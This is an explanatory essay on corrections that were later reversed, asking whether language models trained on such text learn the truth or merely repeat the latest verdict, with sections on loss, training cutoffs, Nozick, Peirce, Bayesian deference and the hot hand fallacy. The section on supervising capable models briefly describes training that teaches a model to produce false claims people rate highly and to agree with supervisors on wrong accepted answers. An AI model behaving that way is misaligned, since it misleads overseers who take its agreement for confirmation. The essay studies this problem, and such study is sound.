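# Corrections that were later reversed: tracking truth versus tracking later consensus

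## Background: corrections and how a language model learns from them

A correction is a text in which someone names an earlier claim and calls it false or misleading. Newspapers print corrections, health agencies issue them as revised guidance, and fact-checking organisations publish mostly corrections. Many corrections stand, but in some cases an authority later re-examines the question and adopts the opposite verdict, which makes the first correction a reversed correction.

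Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their knowledge from text. For some questions, that text contains a claim, a correction and a later correction of that correction. It isn't obvious whether a model learns enough about the subject itself, such as a food or a disease, to work out which document is right, or learns which verdict came last and repeats it. When the last verdict is right, both methods give the same answer, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. Reversed corrections are interesting because the two methods can give different answers before the reversal, when the latest verdict is wrong.

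The latest authority is the most recent official or expert verdict available at a given date. Later consensus is what most qualified experts hold at some date after the correction appeared. The two can differ, because an agency can announce a verdict before most experts share it or keep one after most have abandoned it. Either can be wrong, though an outsider often has no better evidence of the truth. Roughly, an answer tracks the truth if different facts would change it, and tracks consensus if a different accepted verdict would change it.

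### Next-token prediction and its loss

Developers build a language model in phases, and the question about corrections starts in the first, pre-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pre-training as training the model to predict what comes next, given the beginning of a document such as a book, a news article or a web forum thread. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. In post-training, the developer adjusts the base model into an assistant, for instance by reinforcing helpful and accurate responses.

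The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a piece of a word. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard definition: for any run of preceding tokens, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole document is the product of these. Training looks for the parameters that make the training documents as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising a sum called the cross-entropy loss:

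loss = −Σ ln p(token k | tokens 1 to k−1)

At each position, the training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. If a document reads "later trials showed that the earlier advice was" and the next word is "wrong", a model that gave "wrong" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats (the nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). A model that gave it a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.303 nats, about 22 times as much. The loss is zero if the model gave the actual next word a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero, so confident mistakes produce large losses. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

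The loss on each token depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that appears in the document, not on whether the sentence is true. As *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) states, a model that could represent any function of its input would therefore have the lowest loss when its probabilities equalled the frequencies with which each token follows the preceding text in the training data.

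For example, suppose a hundred documents put the same yes-or-no question in the same words, and ninety of them continue with "no". A model that gives "no" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.325 nats. The loss would be 0.693 at a probability of 0.5, and 0.470 at 0.99 because the model would be overconfident. A model that gave 0.9 to "yes" would have a loss of 2.083, even if "yes" were the correct answer. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) presents this tendency to match the frequencies in the data as an advantage, because it makes the model's confidence well calibrated whenever the data represent the task well. Text that contains a lot of superseded advice may not represent the task well.

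The idealised result is limited because most long runs of text occur only once, which leaves no table of frequencies to copy. A model with a finite number of parameters has to generalise from other documents, and knowledge of the subject is one thing that can help it do so. This is why one might hope that a model learns what is true by learning to predict text.

### The order of the texts and the training cutoff

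A model may see a correction long before the claim it corrects, because developers commonly shuffle the training documents. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, tested how much the order matters. They generated yearly records from 2000 to 2024 for 25,000 fictional people whose employers and other attributes changed over time, then trained small models on the same records, either in time order or shuffled but dated. The models trained in time order answered well about the period they had seen most recently and poorly about the others. Those trained on the shuffled records did reasonably well on every period.

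The explanation is that the date helps a model predict shuffled text more than ordered text. In shuffled text, conflicting values for one person appear close together, and the year distinguishes them. In ordered text, neighbouring records mostly agree, and Zhao and Zhu calculated that knowing the year then barely reduces the loss. A model can therefore learn the order of a series of verdicts without being trained on them in that order, provided the documents carry dates.

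Corrections differ importantly from these records because the right answer doesn't change with the year the way it does when a person changes jobs. When an agency reverses its advice about a food, the food is the same as before and only the agency's judgment has changed. A model that has stored "the answer in 2010" and "the answer in 2020" will predict dated documents about the food very well, but so far it has learned only a history of opinion.

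A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text is included in its training data. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, the date to which the model's demonstrated knowledge of a given source corresponds, and finds that the two are often far apart. It attributes the gap to the large amount of old text in new web crawls and to deduplication procedures that handle near-copies badly. *LLMLagBench* (2025) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic stated a cutoff of January 2025, the model itself answered April 2024, and the benchmark's test located changepoints in February 2023 and December 2024.

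A model's training text includes only verdicts published before its cutoff. If a correction was reversed after that date, the text still presents the correction as current. A model that relies on verdicts then has no later one to repeat, while a model that can weigh the evidence already published might, in principle, reach the answer that the authorities later adopted. Even when the reversal came before the cutoff, new crawls still collect old text, so the training text can contain many copies of the superseded verdict and few of its replacement. The model then has to infer which verdict is the latest.

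### Why corrections look like a lesson in truth

Whoever writes a correction usually writes later than the author of the claim and usually knows more, for example because new trial results or documents have become available. Knowing the facts helps a language model predict the word "wrong" in a correction. Here, "knowing" means only that the model's parameters hold information from which it can compute the right answer.

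Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made an early, general version of this argument in the debate over how capable language models can become. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) points out that the internet contains the results sections of scientific papers and news reports of a particular day's events. Predicting those outcomes can be much harder than recording them, which is all the writers had to do. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement even after a model matches the writers' ability. Yudkowsky added that models are trained to predict human errors, which is different from making them. Corrections pair an error with its repair, so they seem especially well suited to this kind of learning.

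*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AGI Friday, borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors are writing up patients with a new disease that none of them understands. They record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A crude predictor might predict "fever" because coughs and fevers often appear in the same paragraph. But to keep getting better at predicting such case histories, a model would eventually have to encode something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors never had. By the same reasoning, a model with a good enough theory could predict that a mistaken early account of the disease would later need correcting.

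There is some direct evidence that telling true from false lowers the loss. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) examined a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked whether each mentioned event happened. Among the mentions the annotators were certain about, about 2.1% were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false roughly twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were distributed at random. A model that has detected one false statement can therefore predict better by treating another as more likely. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a small artificial model on paired statements, and it developed an internal signal separating true contexts from false ones.

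A model can also predict the same correction text by knowing what the latest authority says. Corrections tend to name their source, such as an agency's new advice or a review's conclusion. A model that has stored the verdict, who issued it and when can assign probability 0.9 to "wrong" and incur a loss of 0.105 nats. A model that understands the disease would incur the same loss, so training on that document doesn't favour understanding. Marks and colleagues argue that accurate prediction requires both knowing facts about the world and modelling the beliefs of the people who appear in the text and of those who wrote it. Either ability might be enough to predict a correction.

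This doubt applies to the artificial half of the experiment on news articles. In the small model's training data, Ravfogel and colleagues treated the attribute that appears most often for a subject as the "true" one. That simplification is sensible for studying how the signal arises, but the same signal would have arisen if the most frequent answer had been a popular mistake.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed frequency as a factor by giving each of 5,000 mathematical problems two worked solutions, one correct and one wrong. A model that only reproduced frequencies would split its probability evenly between correct and wrong solutions. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) mildly preferred the correct solution, giving it 59.0% of the probability, and smaller models showed no preference.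 When all the errors of a type came from one consistent false rule, training did not filter out the rule. The correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below half to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

This is one author's work with very small models, and the models favored the correct answer somewhat more when the false rule was built differently. The contrast is still relevant to corrections, because a mistaken medical consensus is much more like the consistent rule than like random errors. Many documents repeat the same wrong answer and give the same reasons for it. A real model has resources that Krestnikov's lacked, above all other text that conflicts with the mistake, but how much they help has to be tested.

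### Supervising models that know more than their supervisors

Developers rely on human judgement to train and check their models. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) notes that such training can teach a model to copy human mistakes or to produce false claims that people rate highly. It adds that the problem may grow as models take on work that people judge less reliably.

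*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports results on a task that pre-trained models do much better than people. Five annotators gave perfectly consistent labels, but only about 60% were correct. A method that used no human labels reached 80% accuracy, as high as training on the correct answers. The researchers could tell the model was more accurate because they had the correct answers. A supervisor without those answers would have seen the model contradict consistent human labels on at least a fifth of the items, and might reasonably have concluded that the model was wrong.

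These label-free methods look for a logically consistent way to divide statements into true and false. Accepted opinion is consistent in this way too, since people who accept a claim generally reject its negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for one leading method, arbitrary features can meet the consistency requirement as well as knowledge does. They also found that existing methods seemed to pick out whatever feature was most prominent inside the model. Canavan and colleagues name human beliefs among the features that might be more prominent than truth. They did not test human beliefs directly, but they did test political leaning, using statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Most methods sorted the statements by politics even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. None of the techniques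 they tried performed reliably on any of their three challenges, though the models tested were versions of Llama 3.1, which are much less capable than the best models of 2026.

If correction text has taught a model to work out what is true, its disagreement with accepted opinion is information that a supervisor badly needs. If the model has instead learned to give the latest accepted answer, it will agree with its supervisors even when that answer is wrong, and they may take the agreement for confirmation. A supervisor who can check answers only against accepted opinion would mark down a model that answered those questions correctly.

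## What it means to track truth or to track later consensus

Robert Nozick introduced the idea of tracking in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) as part of an account of knowledge. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his four conditions for a person S to know that p, where p stands for any statement:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe it.
4. If p were true, S would believe it.

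A lucky guess can meet conditions 1 and 2. Conditions 3 and 4, which philosophers call sensitivity and adherence, are meant to exclude luck. Someone who reads a working thermometer meets both, because a colder room would have produced a lower reading and a different belief. Someone who reads a broken thermometer that happens to show the right temperature has a true belief but fails condition 3. The idea of sensitivity is somewhat older than Nozick's book. Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, find versions of it in work by Fred Dretske (1971) and Alvin Goldman (1976).

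The word "if" in these conditions covers only situations close to the actual one. Nozick also had to specify how the person came by the belief, and Baumann's *Is Knowledge Safe?* uses Nozick's own example to show why. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill or dead, other people would tell her he was well to spare her feelings, so she would still believe it. She seems to fail condition 3, yet she plainly knows that he is well, because she can see him. Nozick therefore held the method fixed and asked what she would believe if he were ill and she were looking at him. The same applies to a dietitian who has read the trials of a food but would otherwise have relied on an agency's word. Whether she tracks the truth depends on what she would have concluded from reading different trials.

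Consensus-tracking has the same form, with "the accepted verdict is p" in place of "p is true". The person would believe p if the accepted verdict were p, and would not believe p if it were not.

As they stand, the two definitions overlap. Suppose a food agency tests additives well, and a reader believes whatever it announces. If an additive were unsafe, the agency would find this out and say so, and the reader would stop believing it was safe. The reader therefore meets Nozick's conditions without knowing any toxicology. To separate the two kinds of tracking, one has to vary the facts and the accepted verdict independently. A belief tracks truth if a change in the facts alone would change it, and tracks consensus if a change in the verdict alone would.

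This definition is stricter than Nozick's, but failing to meet it is no criticism of a reader who trusts a good agency. That reader may well know that the additive is safe, and most people's medical knowledge is of this kind. But someone who hopes to learn the truth from corrections can't track it in this sense if they have only the verdict, however clever they are. With the verdict fixed, the facts can influence a belief only through other evidence, such as trial data, a photograph or a contradiction between two documents.

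For a language model, "belief" has to mean something like the answer the model gives or the probability it assigns to that answer. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists as an open problem whether a language model has a single set of beliefs or expresses the beliefs of different agents depending on the context. If the beliefs it expresses depend on the context, the same model might track the truth in one context and the consensus in another.

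### Four combinations of fact and verdict

On a yes-or-no question, the fact and the accepted verdict can combine in four ways. For each combination, the table shows what someone would believe if they tracked the fact perfectly, and what they would believe if they tracked the verdict perfectly instead.

| Fact | Accepted verdict | Truth-tracker believes | Consensus-tracker believes | Separating case? |
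|---|---|---|---|---|
| p is true | p | p | p | No |
| p is true | not p | p | not p | Yes |
| p is false | p | not p | p | Yes |
| p is false | not p | not p | not p | No |

Tracking truth and tracking accepted opinion lead to different answers only on questions where accepted opinion is wrong. If accepted opinion is right 95% of the time, only one question in twenty can show which of the two a person or a model tracks. People who share the accepted opinion can't identify that question at the time, because they would have to give up the opinion to do so.

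When a correction rejects a false claim, consensus differs from the truth until the correction is accepted. When it rejects a true claim, consensus differs from the truth from then until someone reverses the correction. Reversed corrections are useful because, in hindsight, they point to periods when tracking truth and tracking consensus probably gave different answers.

A correct answer in a separating case doesn't by itself show truth-tracking. A contrarian who always rejected the accepted verdict would be right in both separating cases and wrong in both of the others. Telling a truth-tracker from a contrarian also requires looking at questions where the accepted verdict is right.

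### Which verdict, and when?

Accepted verdicts can change, so a language model's answer could match the verdict at the model's training cutoff, the verdict at some later date, or the truth. Suppose an agency issued a correction in 2008 that called a claim false, and a developer trained a model on text up to 2015. In 2020, a researcher looks up the agency's current position. There are four possibilities.

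| Verdict in 2015 | Verdict in 2020 | Truth about the claim | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | A sound correction still stands |
| False | True | True | The agency has reversed a mistaken correction |
| False | True | False | The agency has reversed a sound correction |
| False | False | True | A mistaken correction still stands |

The table assumes that everyone is answering the same question throughout, which a change of definition can upset.

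The researcher can observe the two verdicts but not the truth, so the natural test is to score the model against the 2020 verdict. A model that tracked the truth would do well whenever that verdict was right, but would lose marks if the agency had reversed a sound correction or still stood by a mistaken one. In the second case, a model that repeated the 2015 verdict would gain marks for repeating the agency's mistake.

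Predicting a later verdict is also a different skill from inferring the truth. A model might predict a reversal without any information about the food itself, because its training text showed that agencies in other countries had changed their advice or that the agency had appointed a new panel. It might also infer the truth about the food but be wrong about the agency's verdict in 2020 because the agency was slow. If a model trained on text up to 2015 predicts a reversal in 2019, it is doing more than repeating the verdict at its cutoff, but it is harder to tell whether it has inferred anything about the food.

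### Peirce and the end of inquiry

One might reply that truth and consensus coincide if one waits long enough. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1878) defined truth as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example is the speed of light. One investigator studies the transits of Venus, another the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others use the methods of the physicists Fizeau and Foucault. Their results may differ at first, but they converge as each investigator improves their method.

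Peirce had just defined the real as whatever has its character independently of what anybody thinks, and he saw that this seemed to conflict with treating truth as an opinion. He answered that reality need only be independent of what any finite number of people think, not of thought in general. None of the people who hold opinions along the way decides what the final opinion will be.

Peirce also conceded that human perversity might delay the final opinion indefinitely, and even that everyone might accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts. He thought this wouldn't make the proposition true, because a later race able to investigate would eventually reach the true opinion. So on his view, no actual date is the end of inquiry. An agency's 2020 verdict is one more opinion along the way, as its 2008 verdict was, and being later doesn't make it true. Atkins (2018), in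 *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion*, reports that Peirce later put the point hypothetically, claiming that truth is what people would believe if they could figure out the right method of inquiry. That version depends even less on what experts believe in a given year.

The definition also has trouble with facts that have left no trace. Peirce replied that it is "unphilosophical" to suppose that investigation, carried far enough, would fail to settle a question with a clear meaning. He pointed out that a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. His reply gives reason for hope about lost facts in general, but little reason to expect that investigation would recover a particular one, such as what two politicians said in an unrecorded meeting.

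Peirce's example is useful even to someone who doesn't accept his definition. The measurements of the speed of light deserved trust because investigators using different methods arrived at the same figure. A later verdict that rests on new trials by separate groups has some of the same support. A second agency that merely copies the first adds a document in favour of the verdict without any further investigation.

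### When deferring to later opinion is rational

Later opinion can be a good guide without being the end of inquiry. Philosophers have described what it is to defer to someone in terms of probability. Using a variant of terminology from Haim Gaifman's work of 1988, Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, proposes that you treat an authority as an expert on a subject if, for every statement p about it,

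P(p | the authority assigns probability x to p) = x.

The left-hand side is your probability for p, given that the authority assigns p a probability of x. If you treat the weather forecaster as an expert and learn that she gives rain a 60% chance, you give it 60% too.

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen applied the same rule to a person's own future opinions and called it the reflection principle. On the supposition that you will give p a probability of x tomorrow, you should give it x now. It follows that your present probability should equal the average of the probabilities you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely you think you are to have each one.

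Suppose a review of a food will report next month, and you think there is a 25% chance that it will be favourable. After a favourable report you would be 90% sure that the food is safe, and otherwise 30% sure. Your probability today that it is safe should then be the weighted average, 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. Your probabilities will automatically meet this requirement if you plan to revise them by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule. Under this rule, when you learn E, your new probability for a claim is the one you previously gave it on the supposition that E. Your opinion next month deserves deference because it will rest on everything you know today plus the report's contents.

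The expert rule can apply to later consensus too, if you expect later specialists to have all your evidence and more, and to reason at least as well as you do. It need not apply to every subject. *Local Trust*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts the reflection principle, which requires exact agreement with the expert's number, with a form of trust that you can limit to one domain, such as the weather. You could sensibly defer to later cardiologists about statins without deferring to them about anything else.

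If you can foresee which way your opinion will change, something is already wrong with it. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) describes a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and updates it the next morning. Someone studies the forecaster's manual and finds that the morning figure will be below 20% whatever data come in overnight. If the morning figures are reliable, it will rain after fewer than 20 of every 100 such evenings, so the evening figure of 50% is much too high. Van Fraassen's more general principle, which also covers imprecise opinions, is that your present opinion must lie within the range of opinions you think you may come to hold.

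The principle allows an agency to expect reversals. An agency that is 95% sure of each of its corrections can expect later evidence to overturn about one in twenty, provided it can't tell which. The average of its possible later opinions is still 95%. But if the agency knows that its next review will leave it only 60% sure of a particular correction whatever the new trials show, it should not announce 95% today.

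Van Fraassen considers a case in which he has just read a convincing article and is 98% sure that croissants are healthy, but knows that he often changes his mind about nutrition. Most of the precise probabilities he might hold later are lower than 0.98, so their average is lower too, and his present confidence seems to violate the principle. He replies that he may well have only a vague opinion later, with no upper limit on how likely he takes the claim to be. That may make his position consistent, but a reader who has seen advice on some food change four times would do better to be less sure of the fifth article.

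Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, discusses a harder case devised by Luc Bovens. A scientist at a small-town university believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs answers that she should lower her confidence now if she really expects the coming evidence not to be misleading, even though expecting contrary evidence isn't the same as having it. An official who has just signed a correction may be in the same position. If most corrections like it have failed for good reasons, that record is already evidence about this one, even though nobody yet knows what the objection will be.

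### Biased successors and lost evidence

All of this assumes that opinion improves with time. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards the rocks, but that gives him little reason to want it now. In a 1991 example by David Christensen, which Briggs retells, a drug makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Under the reflection principle, if you know you will take the drug tomorrow, you should be 99% sure today that you will be able to fly then.

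Van Fraassen defended the principle by arguing that what people say under hypnosis or torture doesn't express their own opinions, so the principle doesn't apply to it. Where people do keep control of their judgment, he thought that integrity commits them to changing their minds only for good reasons. His example is a scientist whose team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and who will have that deficiency for the next five years. The scientist should resolve to discount any growing sympathy for materialism. This is reasonable to ask of a person, but it doesn't carry over well to later consensus, because nobody today can make such a resolution on behalf of the experts of 2040.

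Briggs's solution does carry over, because it treats expected bias as a quantity to subtract:

P(p | later opinion in p is r) = r − D.

Here D is the amount by which you expect r to exceed the probability supported by the later evidence. Briggs works through Patrick Maher's example of Persi, a magician so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you about a coin toss. You are 90% sure that he knows the result; if he doesn't, he is guessing. If he reports heads, the chance that he is right is 0.9 plus half of 0.1, or 0.95. You will give heads a probability of 1, so D is 0.05, and your present probability of heads, given that you will be certain of it, should be 0.95. Similarly, if you expect a future panel with ties to an industry to announce 0.9 when its evidence supports only 0.7, you should treat its 0.9 as 0.7.

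This adjustment is needed only when the bias is predictable. If you think later experts are as likely to overrate the evidence as to underrate it, the errors can cancel, D may be close to zero, and simply deferring to them gives roughly the right answer. Most disagreements about whether to trust an institution are about D. The formula doesn't settle them, but a critic who uses it has to estimate how far the institution leans and in which direction.

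Later opinion can also be worse because evidence has been lost. In a 1991 example from William Talbott, a person eating spaghetti for dinner expects to forget the meal. She will later remember only that she has spaghetti on about 10% of evenings, so she will assign a probability of 0.1 to having had it on this one. She shouldn't adopt that probability now, while she can see the spaghetti. Institutions also lose evidence when witnesses die or a laboratory discards its raw data, and a later panel may then reach a worse verdict even if it reasons well.

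Elga's remedy is to defer to what the authority would think if it had your extra evidence. He calls an authority that you treat in this way a guru:

P(p | the authority has probabilities P′) = P′(p | X),

where X is everything relevant that you know and the authority doesn't. Suppose the weather forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, but you have secretly been seeding the clouds. You shouldn't adopt her 5%, and you shouldn't ignore her either. You should ask what she would forecast if she knew about the seeding. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes a different approach to forgetting and adds a backward-looking principle for changes of opinion that make things worse.

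Even so, Elga thinks complete deference is rarely justified. If the forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you would conclude she had gone mad. You should also have some doubt about your own ability to pick good advisers. He leaves open how much to defer in a given field, which he calls a huge and difficult question. For corrections, the answer depends partly on how often they are right.

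### How much evidence outweighs a correction?

Suppose that corrections in some field are right 95% of the time. This is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, not a measured rate. Before considering anything else, a reader should give a new correction odds of 19 to 1. The reader then finds independent evidence that favours the corrected claim by 30 to 1, meaning that one would be 30 times as likely to find it if the claim were true as if the correction were right. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds:

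odds for the correction = 19/1 × 1/30 = 19/30

probability of the correction = 19/(19 + 30) = 19/49 ≈ 0.39

A reader who defers to the correction still gives it a probability of 0.95, while a reader who weighs the evidence now thinks the original claim is more likely to be true, though far from certain. The second reader still takes the correction's good record into account. Without that record, starting from even odds, the same evidence would have left the correction with a probability of only about 0.03.

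The probability that a correction is right depends on both the field's record of corrections and the evidence against this one. If 95% of the field's corrections have been right, evidence of 10 to 1 against a correction lowers its probability to 0.66, and evidence of 19 to 1 lowers it to an even chance. If 99% have been right, evidence of 30 to 1 still leaves the probability at 0.77, and it would be sensible to go on believing the correction.

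Independence matters because if the authority had already considered the same evidence, its verdict would reflect that evidence and the reader would be counting it twice. The right answer might then be close to 0.95 after all. Elga's cloud-seeder therefore has to ask what the forecaster already knows. Someone who finds a damning trial in the reference list of the review that dismissed it has much weaker grounds for doubting the review than someone who finds a trial published afterwards.

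The reader must also judge the strength of the evidence correctly. If evidence that seems to be worth 30 to 1 is really worth 3 to 1, the correct probability is 19/22, or 0.86. The deferring reader's 0.95 is much closer to that than 0.39 is. People who regularly overrate their own discoveries would do better to defer.

Researchers can compare language models against Bayesian calculations of this kind. Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on noisy sentences generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. They then edited the language model, changing its parameters so that it gave a new answer to a particular prompt. Its probabilities for related facts consistently diverged from those of the Bayesian model. The setting was simplified, and an edit is a much cruder way to deliver a correction than a document that explains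 it. Hase and colleagues point out that a typical edit, such as "The Space Needle is in London", comes with no source or supporting evidence. Without a source, there is no record of past corrections for calculating odds of 19 to 1. They also stress that agents with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so a model that answered 0.6 in the example wouldn't necessarily be reasoning badly.

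The two readers are hard to tell apart by their overall accuracy. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 corrections are right and 50 are wrong, and that independent evidence against the correction turns up for 30 of the wrong ones (60%) and 19 of the right ones (2%). The deferring reader accepts all 1,000 corrections and is wrong about 50, for an accuracy of 95.0%. The other reader rejects the 49 corrections that have evidence against them. That reader wrongly rejects 19 and wrongly accepts the 20 mistaken corrections for which no evidence turned up, for an accuracy of 96.1%. On the 50 mistaken corrections alone, the deferring reader is never right and the other is right 30 times.

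## When a correction counts as overturned

Journalists say an authority has "reversed itself" in at least five different situations, some of which give no reason to think the original correction was false.

A correction is most clearly overturned when the authority adopts the opposite verdict. Suppose again that 95% of the corrections in some field are right, and that the authority later reverses 40% of the wrong ones and 1% of the right ones (all three rates are invented for the arithmetic). A reader who knows only that a correction was reversed should put the odds that it was right at 19/1 × 1/40 = 19/40, a probability of 0.32. The correction was probably wrong, but there is about a one in three chance that the reversal is the mistake.

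An authority may instead withdraw a correction because it now considers the question unsettled. This can happen to a sound correction if its supporting study turns out to be weak. If the authority withdraws 20% of its mistaken corrections and 4% of its sound ones, a withdrawn correction still has a 0.79 probability of being right. Withdrawal is some evidence against a correction, but much weaker evidence than a reversal, and it doesn't establish the original claim.

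Advice can change while the finding behind it stays the same, because advice also depends on the drawbacks of following it and on what people would do instead. Suppose an agency finds that a food slightly raises the risk of a disease and advises people to avoid it. It later learns that people are replacing the food with something worse, so it drops the advice. The agency still thinks the food raises the risk. Dropping the advice is not evidence against that finding, although journalists may well call it a reversal.

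A change of definition can also turn a true sentence into a false one without any mistake about the facts. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared other bodies from the neighbourhood of its orbit. Astronomers wanted a definition partly because they had found many objects similar to Pluto beyond Neptune. Pluto fails the last condition, but people who called it a planet in 1990 were not wrong, given what the word meant then.

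Othniel Charles Marsh named the dinosaurs Apatosaurus in 1877 and Brontosaurus in 1879. In 1903 Elmer Riggs concluded that the two belonged to one genus, so under the rules of naming the older name took precedence. In 2015 Emanuel Tschopp, Octávio Mateus and Roger Benson compared many skeletons and argued that the two differ enough to be separate genera after all. How much the skeletons differ is a matter of fact, and their study is evidence that Riggs underrated the differences. But the threshold for a separate genus is partly a convention, so the study shows that he was wrong about the genus only if one accepts the threshold it used.

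Finally, an authority may reverse its own reversal, which puts the first correction back in force. If the question and the facts have stayed the same, exactly one of the two reversals was a mistake, and a reader must compare the evidence for each to decide which. The latest reversal favours the first correction, but the fact that the authority has reversed itself twice on this question is a reason to trust its announcements less.

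### False, unreasonable or overconfident

Even a correction that was certainly false may have been reasonable when it was made. Suppose several good trials make it 90% likely that a food supplement does nothing, and an agency says it probably does nothing. The agency will be wrong in one such case out of ten, even though it judged the evidence correctly and stated its confidence accurately.

If the agency had said that the supplement certainly does nothing, it would have been overconfident in all ten cases, including the nine where it was right. If it had ignored the trials and repeated a rumour, its correction would have been unreasonable even if true. So a later verdict can't by itself show that an earlier one was unreasonable. That depends on the evidence available when the authority issued the correction.

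A reversed correction is more useful for testing whether a language model tracks truth or consensus if someone could have found the mistake from what was known before the model's training cutoff. If all the evidence published by then supported the mistaken correction, a model that weighed the evidence well would have accepted it, as would a model that followed consensus.

### The hot hand in basketball

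In one such case, a reader can check the main step by hand. Many basketball players and fans believe in the "hot hand", meaning that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. In 1985, *The Hot Hand in Basketball*, by Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky, called this belief a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". According to *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2019), this was the academic consensus for the next three decades.

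The main experiment used 26 players from Cornell University's men's and women's teams. Nearly all of them took 100 shots, from a distance where the experimenters expected them to make about half. On average, the players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. The difference, about 3 percentage points before rounding, was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.49).

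Gilovich and his colleagues assumed that a player with a constant chance of success would show no difference on average. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved this wrong. Their simplest example is a fair coin flipped three times. For each of the eight possible sequences, they calculate the share of heads among the flips that immediately follow a head (H).

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among those flips | Share of heads |
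|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first two sequences drop out because they have no head in the first two places. The other six are equally likely, so the average share is

(0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12 ≈ 0.417.

The coin is still fair. Across the six sequences, eight flips follow a head, and four of those are heads. The average falls below one half because it weights every sequence equally, however many flips the sequence contributes. HHH contributes two heads but counts no more than HTT, which contributes one tail. The 1985 analysis also weighted unequal samples equally, since it calculated a percentage for each player and then averaged those percentages.

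The result is easy to misreport. Gusfield (2015) wrote *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips* to correct what he considered numerical errors in a New York Times article about it.

The bias shrinks as sequences get longer, at a rate that depends on the length of the streak. For a streak of one, *Alternative proof for the bias of the hot hand statistic* (2024) derives the expected share for n attempts, each with a probability p of success:

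expected share = p / (1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1)) − (1 − p) / (n − 1)

With three fair flips this is 2/3 − 1/4, which is 5/12 again. With 100 flips it is 0.495, so the bias is almost gone. But Miller and Sanjurjo calculate that, in 100 flips, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is only about 0.35. A head that follows a streak extends it, so the next flip also counts, while a tail ends it. Sequences in which streaks continue therefore contain many flips that follow a streak, but each sequence counts only once in the average.

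### How the bias hid the streaks

The bias lowers a player's measured success rate after a run of hits and raises it after a run of misses. Miller and Sanjurjo found that for a player who takes 100 shots with a constant 50% chance of hitting each one, the measured rate is on average 8 percentage points lower after three straight hits than after three straight misses. The Cornell players' small positive difference was therefore well above what consistent shooters would have produced.

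When they corrected for each player's shooting percentage and number of shots, the average difference rose from 3 percentage points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. Nineteen of 25 players now shot better after hits than after misses (one other player never took a shot after three hits in a row). By comparison, the gap between the median and the best three-point shooter in the National Basketball Association in the 2015–16 season was 12 percentage points.

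A second method, the permutation test, avoids the bias without a formula and gave a similar result. It shuffles a player's hits and misses many times and counts how often the shuffled order gives a difference as large as the real one. The bias affects the shuffled sequences just as it affects the real one, so the comparison is fair. Anyone with the data can repeat the test.

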